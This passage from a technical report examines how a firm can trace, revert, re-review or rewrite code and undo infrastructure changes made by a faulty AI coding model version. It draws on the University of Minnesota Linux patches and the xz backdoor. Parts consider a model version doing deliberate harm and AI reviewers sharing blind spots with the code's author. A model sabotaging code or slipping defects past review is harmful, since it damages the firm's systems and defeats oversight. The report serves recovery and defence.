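The clearest difference in the table is that agents' code receives bug fixes more often. A fix improves the product but makes the original commit harder to remove, because the fix depends on it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a firm that discovers a fault after 47 days will find many fixes already in place.

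They also found that, for 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, the agent product that did the work also opened the fix. If the product was still running the faulty version, the fix belongs to the suspect set and can be reverted with the commit it corrects. If a person or another version wrote the fix, reverting the original commit may leave a correction to code that no longer exists. People account for a larger share when all edits are counted, not just fixes, and in the re-analysis by Rahman and colleagues they made most of the changes to agents' code by every count.

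Many defects stay in the code for months. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers on 302,579 commits by AI tools in 6,299 repositories and tracked 464,900 of the problems that the commits introduced. They found that 22.7% of these were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems were minor, such as unused variables, and 6% were errors that could make a program fail. When two of the researchers checked 99 cases by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm, and the tracking was wrong about as often. They did not compare the AI commits with human ones.

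| Age of the problem | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of problems that remain does not fall steadily with age. This is weak evidence because the groups come from different projects and periods, but it suggests that most problems that disappear do so fairly early and that the rest tend to stay. If so, relying on ordinary maintenance to remove a faulty version's mistakes would leave about a fifth of them in place while more code is built on top of them.

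In one case, Devin passed an undefined variable to a function in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, which made the program fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later by deleting the bad argument and leaving the rest of the commit in place.

This may be one reason why reverts are so rare. Khosravani and Mockus interpret the low revert rates for Claude Code and Aider as signs of stability. That is plausible for recent commits, which are easy to revert. For older ones, a low rate could equally mean that developers found a revert too difficult and corrected the code by hand. Xia and Miller found no significant difference between agents and people in how often later reverts removed lines they had written. They estimated the rate for agents at 1.42 times the human rate, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so the true rate could be lower or higher than the human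 one.

### Reverting the invented firm's labelled changes

The invented firm has labels for 2,040 of the faulty version's changes. If it tries to revert each one separately in a scratch copy of the repository and 20% produce a conflict, an engineer has to work through 408 changes by hand. The other 1,632 merge cleanly, but if a tenth of those break the build or a test, the firm finds another 163 problems.

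The remaining 1,469 reverts look successful. If one in 20 removes something that a later change silently relies on, as the export relied on cents, about 73 will make the product give wrong results, and neither Git nor the tests will show which. All these rates are assumptions. The one-in-20 rate is the hardest for a real firm to estimate, because the firm learns of such a case only when somebody notices the wrong result.

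Reverting all 2,040 labelled changes together, newest first, would cause fewer conflicts, because the faulty version's later edits to its own code would be removed before the earlier ones. It would not prevent conflicts with later changes by people and other versions, or with the 360 faulty changes that have no label.

### Working habits that make removal easier

A revert undoes a whole commit. If an agent fixes a bug and reorganizes a file in the same commit, the firm can't undo the reorganization without bringing back the bug, unless somebody separates the two changes by hand. It is easier to put them in separate commits from the start. For commits that already mix changes, Muylaert and De Roover, in *Untangling Source Code Changes Using Program Slicing*, propose separating them automatically by grouping the edits that affect the same part of the program's behaviour.

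Agents don't always split their work into small commits unprompted. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) covers 31,268 pull requests by agents and 6,135 by people, and reports a median of one commit per pull request for agents and two for people. The agents' pull requests were also smaller, so a single commit was often reasonable, but reverting it removes every change it contains.

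Small commits take longer to test. Each one should build and pass the tests without the next, or removing the next will leave the product broken. If the tests take ten minutes, splitting one commit into five raises the total from ten minutes to fifty. Small commits can also still depend on each other. If the second needs the first, a firm that removes the first must also remove the second.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a repository, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably weak evidence against splitting the same work into smaller commits, because harder tasks take more commits and go wrong more often.

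A second useful rule is to put only one session's work in each commit. The firm can then remove all of a suspect session's code changes without touching anyone else's work, and each commit comes from one model version unless the session switched versions. The rule is somewhat inconvenient because engineers who correct the agent's code have to commit their corrections separately, and the team has to give up squash merges that combine several sessions. The commit history also becomes longer and harder to read.

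A feature flag is a setting that controls whether a running program uses the new code or the old, so a firm can withdraw a change without removing its code. If commit 2 had put the calculation in cents behind a flag, the firm could have switched it off in seconds. `to_cents` would still exist, so the refunds would keep working, and no merge would be necessary. But the export would still be wrong by a factor of a hundred, because switching off the flag changes what `invoice_total` returns, just as a revert does.

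Flags also take a lot of work to maintain. Both versions of the code have to keep working, and $n$ independent flags allow $2^n$ combinations, or 1,024 for ten flags, which few teams test in full. If everyone runs the product with a flag on for six weeks, nobody knows whether the old code still works with everything added since, so switching the flag off can be as risky as reverting an old change. Teams therefore have to delete flags once they trust the new code, and after that, undoing the change requires a revert. Flags suit new features better than the hundreds of small corrections that agents make, since a flag can easily take more code than the correction.

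None of these habits would have exposed the export's reliance on cents. A test that ran the export with the real `invoice_total` would have exposed it, though such tests are slower and break more often than tests with stand-ins. The firm could also copy Darcs's declared dependencies by having its agents name in each commit message any earlier commits they relied on. This takes almost no effort, but an agent can only list the dependencies it noticed.

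## Choosing between reverting, re-reviewing and rewriting suspect code

Once the firm has a list of suspect changes and some idea of what reverting them would break, it can revert them all, review them all again, review only the riskiest ones, or have the code rewritten from its specification.

### Four choices under three kinds of fault

The best choice depends largely on how the faulty version failed.

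| Choice | Generally worse work | One repeated error | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert everything | Discards mostly good code | Discards mostly good code | Stops the harm soonest, if the firm can spare the code |
| Re-review everything | Finds most defects at a high price | Unnecessary if a search finds the error | Necessary for whatever the firm keeps |
| Examine the riskiest part | Usually the best value | Useful as a check on the search | Misses harm in code that looked safe |
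| Rewrite | Worthwhile for small, bad pieces | Seldom worthwhile | Safest for code that guards money or access |

A rough calculation helps with individual changes. Let $d$ be the chance that a change is defective, $r$ the share of defects that review finds, $h$ the hours a review takes, $D$ the damage in hours of work if a defect stays in place, and $L$ the hours it takes to replace a sound change that the firm has thrown away. Ignoring the time that reverts and repairs take, the expected costs are:

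- leaving the change alone: $dD$
- reviewing it: $h + (1-r)dD$
- reverting it: $(1-d)L$

Suppose 9% of changes are defective, a review takes half an hour and finds 80% of defects, and a lost change takes two hours to replace. Reviewing is then better than leaving the change alone if a defect would do harm equivalent to more than about 7 hours of work, and reverting is better than reviewing if the harm would exceed about 73 hours. A badly aligned button is probably not worth a review, but a security hole in the login page easily justifies a revert. If somebody has hidden the defects and review finds only 40% of them, the threshold for reverting falls to about 24 hours.

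The weak point is $d$, which the firm doesn't know when it has to choose. In 2021 the Linux kernel's developers started with a guess that was badly wrong.

### The University of Minnesota case

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers patches under false names, some with deliberate bugs, to test whether reviewers would notice. In April 2021 the same group sent a batch of poor patches, and Kroah-Hartman suspected that the experiment had resumed. On 20 April he asked maintainers to stop accepting the university's work. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which included Kroah-Hartman, wrote the fullest account, *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021).

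On 21 April Kroah-Hartman announced his first plan in *[PATCH 000/190] Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (2021). He would revert 190 commits immediately, then determine which had been valid and resubmit those. Another 68 needed manual review, in some cases because other developers had already reverted or corrected them. He took those earlier reverts and corrections as proof that the group's patches were "almost universally wrong".

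Other maintainers objected almost at once. By that evening, people had asked to keep 24 of the patches, according to a count by Sudip Mukherjee (quoted in Kroah-Hartman, *revert series of umn.edu commits*, 2021). Linus Walleij (2021) saw nothing wrong with two commits on the list and thought it unfair to punish students for what a researcher had done. Pavel Machek (2021) opposed a huge revert. On 22 April Kees Cook (2021) wrote for the board that the vast majority of the patches seemed to be in good faith.

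The practical objection to a blanket revert, that it removes correct code, applies to a model's work too, though the concern about fairness to students does not. One commit on the list added a check to ethtool, the part of the kernel through which programs control network cards. It guarded against malicious users who changed a request after the kernel had first read it. Reviewers found the check correct, and a blanket revert would have removed it.

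By 29 April Kroah-Hartman had changed the procedure. In *[PATCH 0/7] Second set of revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (2021), he asked maintainers to judge each original commit. He would drop the revert if the commit was valid, or keep the revert and add a correct fix if the commit was wrong. One wrong commit, to a serial-port driver, could cause a crash because it left one component registered when another failed to start.

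He had also looked at the 79 commits, 29% of the 269 in the two sets, that Git could not revert automatically. That is higher than the 20% assumed for the invented firm in the previous section, but many of the kernel commits were two or three years old. Only 7 of the 79 could still be reverted by hand. Most of the others no longer mattered, because somebody had already fixed them or the files were gone.

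The board published its results on 5 May:

| Result of the re-review | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 | 9.0% |
| Already fixed or reverted by other developers | 25 | 5.7% |
| No longer relevant | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older work, from before the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 435 | 100% |

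One of the 39 was correct, because the researchers had meant it to contain a bug but had misunderstood how the driver worked. The project removed it anyway because it had been submitted under a false name. That leaves 64 commits that were wrong when the project accepted them, and ordinary maintenance had dealt with 25 of those before the re-review.

Nobody re-examined a comparable set of commits from other contributors, so it's unclear whether 9% was high for patches of this sort. The group specialized in small fixes to error handling in drivers, which developers can seldom test without the hardware. A firm that re-reviews a faulty version's work should include some changes by a version it trusts, ideally without telling the reviewers which are which. Otherwise it may blame the faulty version for defects that any version would have produced.

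The number of reverts kept shrinking. The final series, *[PATCH 00/69] "Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review* (2021), contained 7 plain reverts and 31 reverts followed by a proper fix. Kroah-Hartman dropped some of these on request. His *[GIT PULL] Char/Misc driver fixes for 5.13-rc3* (2021), sent on 20 May, lists 37 reverts and also undoes one of them. The project ended up reverting about a fifth as many commits as it had first planned. Kroah-Hartman thanked more than 80 developers for their help. A reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 names in the board's report, or about five commits per person.

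### How the board searched for the group's commits

The university's email addresses were not enough to find everything. Some of the researchers had used private addresses or had worked elsewhere before or since, so the board put all the addresses it knew into one search pattern and ran two searches:

```
git log --no-merges -E --grep "$RE"
git log --oneline --no-merges -E --grep "Fixes: (commit )?($SHA_RE)"
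```

The first command finds commit messages that mention any of the addresses, including in lines that credit someone with reporting a bug. The second finds later commits labelled as fixes for one of the suspect ones. Kernel developers name the faulty commit in a "Fixes" line, and these lines record some of the dependencies described in the previous section. The wider search mattered because a 2019 commit that one of the researchers had sent from another university's address also needed reverting.

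Even so, the board missed one person. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added to the board's list a visiting student who had sent four patches from a private account. The project had not merged any of them, so the omission did no harm. But the board learned of the omission only because the university checked the list against its own staff and students. To make a similar check, a firm would need the model provider's request logs, some of which may no longer exist.

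For every commit, the board published a short code showing how it had found the commit, what reviewers decided and what happened next, often with a link to the discussion. Readers can check this much more easily than a bare total, and a firm could use the same format in a spreadsheet.

### The xz backdoor

LWN readers disagreed about the original plan. One argued for immediately reverting everything suspicious and keeping it out until somebody had cleared it, and another replied that nobody could blindly revert 400 patches. The xz case of 2024 suggests that an immediate revert can work when the suspect code is a single package with an older version to return to.

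In March 2024 developers found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of many Linux systems. The backdoor could give an attacker access to servers through SSH, the usual program for remote logins. Lasse Collin, the longtime developer of XZ Utils, writes in *xz backdoor*, under the name Larhzu, that the release files for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor and that his co-maintainer, known as Jia Tan, had created and signed them. The signatures were genuine, but they proved only who had made the files.

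Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, went back to version 5.4.5 on 28 March, the day before the public alert. It labelled the package `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1`, since automatic updates install only higher version numbers. The label caused a small problem, because a program that needed functions introduced in 5.6.0 would have accepted the package even though it lacked them. In July Debian raised the required version for such programs to 5.6.2.

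Version 5.4.5 of XZ still contained earlier work by Jia Tan. *XZ 5.6.x are backdoored and present in many systems* (jpluimers, 2024) quotes a proposal to return to 5.3.1, which predates that work. Going back that far would have meant reapplying later security fixes, and would have broken at least three packages that used newer functions, including dpkg, the program that installs Debian's packages. Debian's changelog goes straight from 5.4.5 to 5.6.2, so Debian evidently waited for the XZ project to vet the rest of the history.

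Velvindron (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported on 31 March that Jia Tan's commits had also disabled the Landlock sandbox, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do if an attacker takes it over. A firm that finds one deliberate defect should therefore look for others.

According to his review notes on Tukaani, the project's website, Collin checked that the commits copied to the older release branches matched the originals, so he had to review only the main branch. He examined translations separately. The commits were unsigned, but he saw no evidence that anyone had committed under a false identity. But he noted that a developer may sometimes record a commit in someone else's name with that person's permission, so the author field alone would not have been conclusive.

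Collin released the cleaned version, XZ 5.6.2, on 29 May, two months after the alert (Larabel, 2024, *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed*). Debian adopted it in June. The project kept the 5.6 series and removed the sabotage from it, although it had more reason to distrust Jia Tan than the kernel developers had to distrust most of the Minnesota group.

Debian quickly returned to an old version, which gave Collin time to do the slow review. A firm can do the same when the faulty model version's work is mostly in one component with a usable earlier release. This is much harder when the changes are scattered across the whole repository, as at the invented firm.

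### Whether newer models make re-review cheap

Neither case involved AI reviewers, and people often argue that re-review now takes less effort because a newer model can do it. The best support for this is the test described earlier, in which Anthropic's review tool found the idle-session bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

This result is encouraging, but it covers a single bug, and Anthropic's engineers already knew which changes contained it. They also gave the tool other repositories for context, which it could not yet use as standard. The bug arose from the interaction of Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer with only one repository would have had much less chance of finding it. Anthropic doesn't say how often Opus 4.7 found the bug in repeated runs, or how many false alarms it raised on sound changes.

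False alarms largely determine how much work the review takes, because somebody has to check each one. Suppose an AI reviewer examines the invented firm's 2,400 changes from the faulty version, 216 of which are defective. It flags 60% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones.

| Method | Hours of human work | Defects found | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every change | 1,200 | 173 | 43 |
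| People check only what the AI reviewer flags | 174 | 130 | 86 |

These rates are assumptions, and the second row also assumes that people recognize every real defect the AI reviewer flags. Using the AI reviewer saves about 85% of the work but leaves twice as many defects. That may be acceptable when the problem is a general loss of quality in ordinary business software, but it probably isn't for code that handles payments.

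The studies described earlier don't show how accurate such reviewers are at finding bugs. The language model that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used judged only bugs that a developer had already found and fixed, which is easier than finding them.

A firm can test an AI reviewer on past changes from the firm's own repository. The firm probably has a few hundred changes that later turned out to contain bugs, and more that have run for a year without trouble. It can run the reviewer on both groups in their original form to get a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for its own code. The reviewer must not have access to the later fixes, and the bugs should be recent enough that the model didn't see the fixes in training, though that shouldn't be a problem for private code. The results may still be a little optimistic, because the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

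For deliberately hidden defects, the Minnesota experiment gives a detection rate only for human reviewers. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN's summary that three of the patches contained real bugs and maintainers accepted none of them. The planted bug was not always the reason for rejection, however. Even if all three rejections counted as detections, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence of how many hidden defects a re-review of thousands of commits would find.

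### When reviewer and author share blind spots

A model may miss a mistake for the same reason that it, or a related model, made it. If both models learned from similar code that a certain function never returns an empty value, one will leave out the check for an empty value and the other will not notice that it is missing. Human colleagues have this problem too, but two versions of one model probably have more in common than two engineers do.

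If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, and 20% when they miss the same ones. Real pairs will be somewhere in between, and the firm can't calculate the combined miss rate from the reviewers' individual detection rates.

Shared blind spots also distort a standard way of estimating how many defects remain. If reviewer A finds $n_A$ defects, reviewer B finds $n_B$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

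$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A n_B}{m}.$$

The reasoning is that if B found half of the defects A found, it probably found half of all defects. Suppose the code has 200 defects, of which A finds 120 and B finds 100. If the reviewers are independent, about 60 defects would overlap and the estimate would be 200, which is correct. If both tend to find the same easy defects, the overlap might be 80, and the estimate would fall to 150. Together the reviewers would have found 140 different defects, so the firm would conclude that only 10 remain when the true number is 60.

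A firm shouldn't assume that a newer model from the same supplier is an independent reviewer, because there is some evidence that newer models keep old weaknesses. In the Veracode results mentioned earlier, Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities about as often as two older Claude models. Similar rates don't prove that the models fail on the same tasks, however, and a model can often spot an error it might have made itself. Anthropic's back-test also shows that one Claude version can find what its predecessor misses.

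It makes sense to have a model from another supplier re-review the code, and to have people read a random sample of the code that model passes. The reviewer should work from the code and the original request, without the faulty version's own summary, because a confident explanation can mislead both people and models. The instructions should be neutral, because a leading question like the one that began Keeper's audit probably produces more false alarms.

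A rollback can make AI review harder because the older version may be worse at reviewing code, as Opus 4.6 was in Anthropic's test. A firm could still use the withdrawn version on isolated copies of the code if the fault has nothing to do with judging code, but it would be hard to be sure of that in the first week.

### Whether the firm can simply rewrite the code

If agents write code quickly, the firm might prefer to discard the suspect code and have a trusted version write it again. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes a large rewrite in which Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, was moved to another programming language. It reports 535,496 lines in 11 days.

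That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, so writing new code need not take long, but reviewing it still does. If an engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour, 535,496 lines take about 1,785 hours, more than four weeks of full-time work for ten people. A firm that distrusts one version's code because nobody reviewed it closely enough gains little by replacing it with unreviewed code from another version.

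Moving a program to a new language is also easier in that developers can use the old program as a guide to what the new one should do, and run the same tests on both. When the old code is suspect, a rewrite that copies its behaviour will copy its errors, so the firm has to work from a specification instead. Few firms have one that covers everything other code relies on. In the billing example from the previous section, the original specification would have put invoice totals in euros. An agent that followed it exactly would have broken the accounts export, which had come to depend on totals in cents.

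Rewriting also creates new defects. If a sound version normally makes a mistake in 5% of changes, redoing all 2,400 would add about 120 defects. That is fewer than the original 216 but considerably more than careful review of the old code would leave. Reviewing the rewritten changes would reduce the number to about 24 but add 1,200 hours of work. Rewritten changes may also remove something that later code silently relies on. At the rate assumed earlier for reverts, one in 20, this would cause about 120 further problems that the firm's tests might not catch.

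Rewriting works well for small pieces of code with a clear purpose. The kernel developers did it 31 times in their final series, each time reverting a faulty fix and writing a correct one. They already knew what was wrong in each case, and many of the replacements were only a few lines long. A firm can also justify rewriting its login or payment code after deliberate harm, because that code is short compared with the whole product and a hidden defect in it could be very expensive. People should write the tests for the new code, or at least check any that the faulty model version wrote.

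### What re-review costs the invented firm

The invented firm has to review 2,040 changes labelled as the faulty version's work and another 608 that a classifier flagged among the unlabelled ones, or 2,648 in total. If 9% of the faulty version's 2,400 changes are defective, the same share that the board found needed fixing, there are 216 defects. Reviewing takes half an hour per change and finds 80% of the defects.

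| What the firm reviews | Changes | Hours | Defects found | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled changes | 2,040 | 1,020 | 147 | 69 |
| Labelled and flagged changes | 2,648 | 1,324 | 170 | 46 |
| Labelled and all unlabelled changes | 5,240 | 2,620 | 173 | 43 |
| All changes | 10,000 | 5,000 | 173 | 43 |

The labels save much more work than they require. The firm spends about 7 hours for each defect it finds among the labelled changes and 13 hours for each one among the unlabelled changes that the classifier flagged. Reviewing the other 2,592 unlabelled changes would take 1,296 hours and find two or three more defects, at about 500 hours each. A general loss of quality hardly justifies that effort, but deliberate harm might, because one of those defects could be the backdoor.

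Of the 46 defects left after reviewing the labelled and flagged changes, about 43 are in code that somebody has just re-reviewed, and about 3 are in changes that the records and the classifier missed. Once the firm has found most of the faulty version's work, it therefore gains more from better reviews than from better tracing. A second, independent reader who also found 80% of defects would cut the 43 to about 9, but this would take another 1,324 hours.

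Ten engineers working full-time would need a little over three weeks to review the 2,648 changes once. At its usual rate, the firm would merge about 4,900 new changes in that time, and some of them would build on code that turns out to be faulty. The engineers should therefore start with changes that many others depend on and those that handle money, control access or delete data. If the riskiest fifth of the list contained half the defects, reviewing that fifth would take 265 hours and find about 85 defects, or roughly one every 3 hours.

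All of this assumes that several versions shared the work, but some firms now use one version for nearly everything. If the faulty version had written 9,000 of the 10,000 changes, perfect labels would cut the review only from 5,000 hours to 4,500. The code would contain about 810 defects, and 162 of them would remain after a complete review. Because the labels would hardly narrow the search, engineers would have to choose what to review by the damage it could do, regardless of which version wrote it.

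## Reversing changes to infrastructure, data and outside systems

Suspect code stays in the repository with its history while a firm reviews it. But the faulty version's agents also resized groups of servers, edited customer records, paid refunds and created passwords for other programs, and a Git revert undoes none of this. Whether the firm can undo an action depends on what it did and whether anybody saved the earlier state.

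### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes by how they affect the state of the world. The examples here come from a firm that runs its own online service.

| Class | Example | What the firm can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading how many servers are running | Nothing needs undoing |
| Exactly undoable | Raising the number of servers from 4 to 10 | Set the number back to 4 |
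| Open to a compensating action | Refunding the wrong customer | Add the amount to the customer's next invoice |
| Irreversible | Posting a database password in public | Replace the password, though people may already have used it |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which normally describes an action that has the same result however many times it is repeated. Setting the number of servers to 10 is idempotent in this sense, but it changes the system and may need undoing, so the useful test is whether the action changed anything.

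They also work out how much is lost in undoing each class of action. An exact inverse usually involves little loss, while a compensating action always involves some. After an irreversible action that conflicts with the user's goal, nobody can fully achieve that goal. A better model can't reduce these losses once the agent has acted. A firm can reduce them beforehand by adding a cancellation function to a tool, or by moving the irreversible step to the end of the task.

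The same action can change class over time. A customer who still buys from the firm will probably accept a correction on the next invoice. If the customer has left and the payment has settled, the firm may never recover the money, and Zhai and colleagues list settled payments as irreversible. Even the scaling example is not fully reversible, because the firm still has to pay for the six extra servers for the time they ran.

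Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever undoes the action already has permission to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. The paper also adds a fifth class, between compensable and irreversible, for changes that need another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work to put right. Changes to credentials and access rights belong in this class.

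Waghmare and Sufi used these classes to label 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 62% of the tools have no effect on the world. Of the other 203, they labelled 31 as exactly undoable and 115 as irreversible. These figures don't reflect how often agents use each tool, and the labels are drafts made with AI help. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools himself, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. His rating matched the draft label for 75 tools, and he rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did. A firm should therefore treat such a label as a first guess and test whether the undo works.

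In one test, the documented way of undoing a Git commit restored the files but lost the record of a merge still in progress.

### Sagas

Databases normally guarantee that a transaction, a group of related changes, happens completely or not at all. To do so, a database may keep other users away from the affected data until the transaction ends, which is acceptable for milliseconds but not for hours. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ that each take effect on their own. Each step $T_i$ that may later need undoing comes with a compensating action $C_i$. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

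$$T_1T_2\cdots T_n \quad\text{or}\quad T_1\cdots T_j\,C_j\cdots C_1.$$

Suppose an agent handles an order by reserving the stock, charging the customer's card and booking a courier. If the courier booking fails, the system refunds the card and then releases the stock. It undoes the steps in reverse order because a later step may rely on an earlier one.

Other people can see and use the results of each step before the saga ends, so a compensating action has to allow for what they have done since. If an agent wrongly credits €20 to an account that holds €100, and the customer then pays in €50, the balance is €170. Restoring the old balance of €100 would wipe out the customer's payment, while subtracting €20 leaves the correct €150. Subtraction works because it commutes with later payments, just as a patch that Darcs can remove from the middle of a history commutes with the patches after it.

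Sagas were designed for failures that happen partway through, but a firm usually discovers a faulty model version after most of its sagas have finished without an error. By then, the compensating actions may no longer work. For example, once a parcel has arrived, the firm can't undo the delivery by cancelling the courier. It has to send a return label and rely on the customer to use it. Firms that write compensating actions would benefit from testing them on orders that are six weeks old.

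*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that generates compensating actions when it plans a workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. If a faulty version generated the plan, its compensating actions are suspect too.

Some compensation only limits the damage. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give two examples of compensation. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed, exchanges cancelled orders. Cancelling a trade comes fairly close to undoing it. After a university data breach, victims received free credit monitoring, which helps them notice if somebody misuses their data but leaves the data with the thief.

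### Why old configuration files do not bring back the old system

Many firms describe their servers, networks and databases in text files that they keep in Git. A program such as Terraform compares these descriptions with what exists and changes what exists to match. Reverting the files to their state before the faulty version and running the program again may not undo all of the faulty version's changes, because the files don't record the running system's history.

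Part of that history is drift, the changes people make by hand without updating the files. Suppose the agent raised the number of servers from 4 to 10, and an engineer later set it to 16 in the cloud provider's web console to cope with a busy sale. Reverting the file during the sale would cut the number from 16 to 4. Terraform shows its planned changes before making them, so an engineer who reads the plan carefully can catch this, but it is easy to miss in a plan covering several hundred reverted settings.

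If the agent deleted a database, restoring its description creates a new, empty database with the old name. The rows must come from a backup, which lacks everything written after it was made. A wrong setting can also destroy data while it is in force. If the agent cut the firm's log retention period from 90 days to 7, changing it back does not recover the deleted logs.

Credentials pose the opposite problem, because they remain when the firm wants them gone. An access key that the agent created directly through the provider's interface may not appear in any file, so Terraform leaves it active. Deleting the key by hand cuts off anyone who copied it, along with any program that has started using it. The firm therefore has to find out what uses each key before deleting it, unless the key has leaked, in which case a short outage is usually the smaller risk.

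Restoring a snapshot of the whole system would avoid some of these gaps but lose any work done after the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small files. An agent edited a file, somebody else sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit.

| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited it | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
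| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Loses the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Loses the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file for a person |

The same problem occurred with databases. When the researchers dropped a table the agent had created, they also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compares the restored system with the old one would have passed. The tests used a handful of artificial files and tables with one edit at a time, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

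An undo can guard against this by checking that the agent's value is still in place. If the firm keeps its scaling settings in a database, the command could be:

```
UPDATE scaling SET servers = 4
WHERE service = 'shop' AND servers = 10;
```

If an engineer has since changed the number to 16, the command finds no matching row and changes nothing. Somebody can then decide what the number should be. The command needs both the value the agent set and the previous value, but many logs record only the value the agent set.

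### Undoing one actor's changes and keeping everyone else's

In 2011 the administrators of kernel.org, the site that distributes Linux, noticed an intruder 17 days after the break-in. According to *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014), they took the site offline for more than a month, reinstalled every suspect server and restored the last backup from before the attack, losing all data written after that backup.

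Researchers had already been working on a less destructive method. Taser (2005) tracked which files an intruder's actions had affected and reversed those changes. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presented Retro, which also re-ran legitimate work that the intruder had influenced. Warp (2011) applied the idea to websites that store their data in a database. All three methods can also be used to undo a faulty agent's changes, by treating the agent as the intruder.

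Retro works in four steps.

1. During normal operation, it logs each action, such as a program reading or writing a file, with its inputs and results.
2. It links the actions into a graph that shows which ones could have influenced which others.
3. Once somebody has identified the unwanted actions, it returns the files they changed to an earlier state.
4. It re-runs the legitimate actions whose inputs are now different, leaves out the unwanted ones, and follows the graph until nothing else changes.

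In an invented example, a file called `services.conf` tells programs which server to use. The faulty version's agent changes the payments entry from server 2 to server 9, which holds old data.

```
1  agent      services.conf: payments = server 9
2  engineer   services.conf: search = server 4
3  search     reads services.conf
4  billing    reads services.conf, writes report.csv
5  accounts   emails report.csv to the auditor

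1 --> 2, 3, 4
2 --> 3, 4
4 --> 5
```

To undo action 1, the system restores the file to its earlier state and reapplies the engineer's edit. The file now lists server 2 for payments and server 4 for search.

The search program read a file that the agent had changed, so the graph links it to the agent. But the program looked up only its own entry, which is still server 4, so the system doesn't need to re-run it. The billing program looked up the payments entry and now gets a different answer, so the system re-runs it and writes a new report.

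No program can take back the email to the auditor. Retro handles such outside effects with compensating actions, which here means sending the auditor the new report with an explanation.

A tool that tracked only whole files would treat actions 2 to 5 as contaminated by the agent. If it undid all of them, it would remove the engineer's correct edit and could break the search. The links to the engineer and the search program are false dependencies, because their actions touched the same file but were not affected by the agent's edit. False dependencies spread quickly through a real system because many programs read the same few files.

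Retro reduces them by recording some actions in more detail. In Kim's example, an intruder adds an account to a server's password file, an administrator adds one for Alice, and Alice logs in. The login program reads the file after the intruder has changed it, but looks up only Alice's entry. Retro re-runs just that lookup, gets the same result and leaves the login in place.

Taser instead offered four policies, each ignoring more kinds of dependence than the last. A policy that ignores more is less likely to undo legitimate work but more likely to miss part of the attack. An administrator who can't tell beforehand which policy suits an attack has to accept one of these risks.

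### What selective undo has achieved, and what it costs

Kim tested Retro on ten attacks: two real ones caught on a decoy machine, two that the researchers designed to be difficult, and six from Taser's evaluation. Retro completely repaired the damage from the first four without undoing any legitimate actions. The original paper reports that Retro also avoided the mistakes earlier systems made on Taser's six attacks, although the user had to make decisions in some repairs.

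Logging everything on a machine slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day, depending on the workload. The lowest figures come from a website for submitting conference papers, with traffic from the last half-hour before a deadline. One server would accumulate between about 190 gigabytes and 7 terabytes of logs over a 47-day fault. Storage is much cheaper now than in 2010, so the slowdown is probably the larger obstacle. Warp, which logs a web application instead of a whole machine, reduced throughput by 24% to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes a day.

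Warp can also start from a corrected program. The administrator supplies the fix, and Warp reruns past requests through the repaired code to find which results would have been different, so nobody has to identify the attacks first. This suits a firm whose agent wrote a bad function that has been processing orders for six weeks. Once the function is fixed, the system can recalculate the affected orders if the firm has kept the requests.

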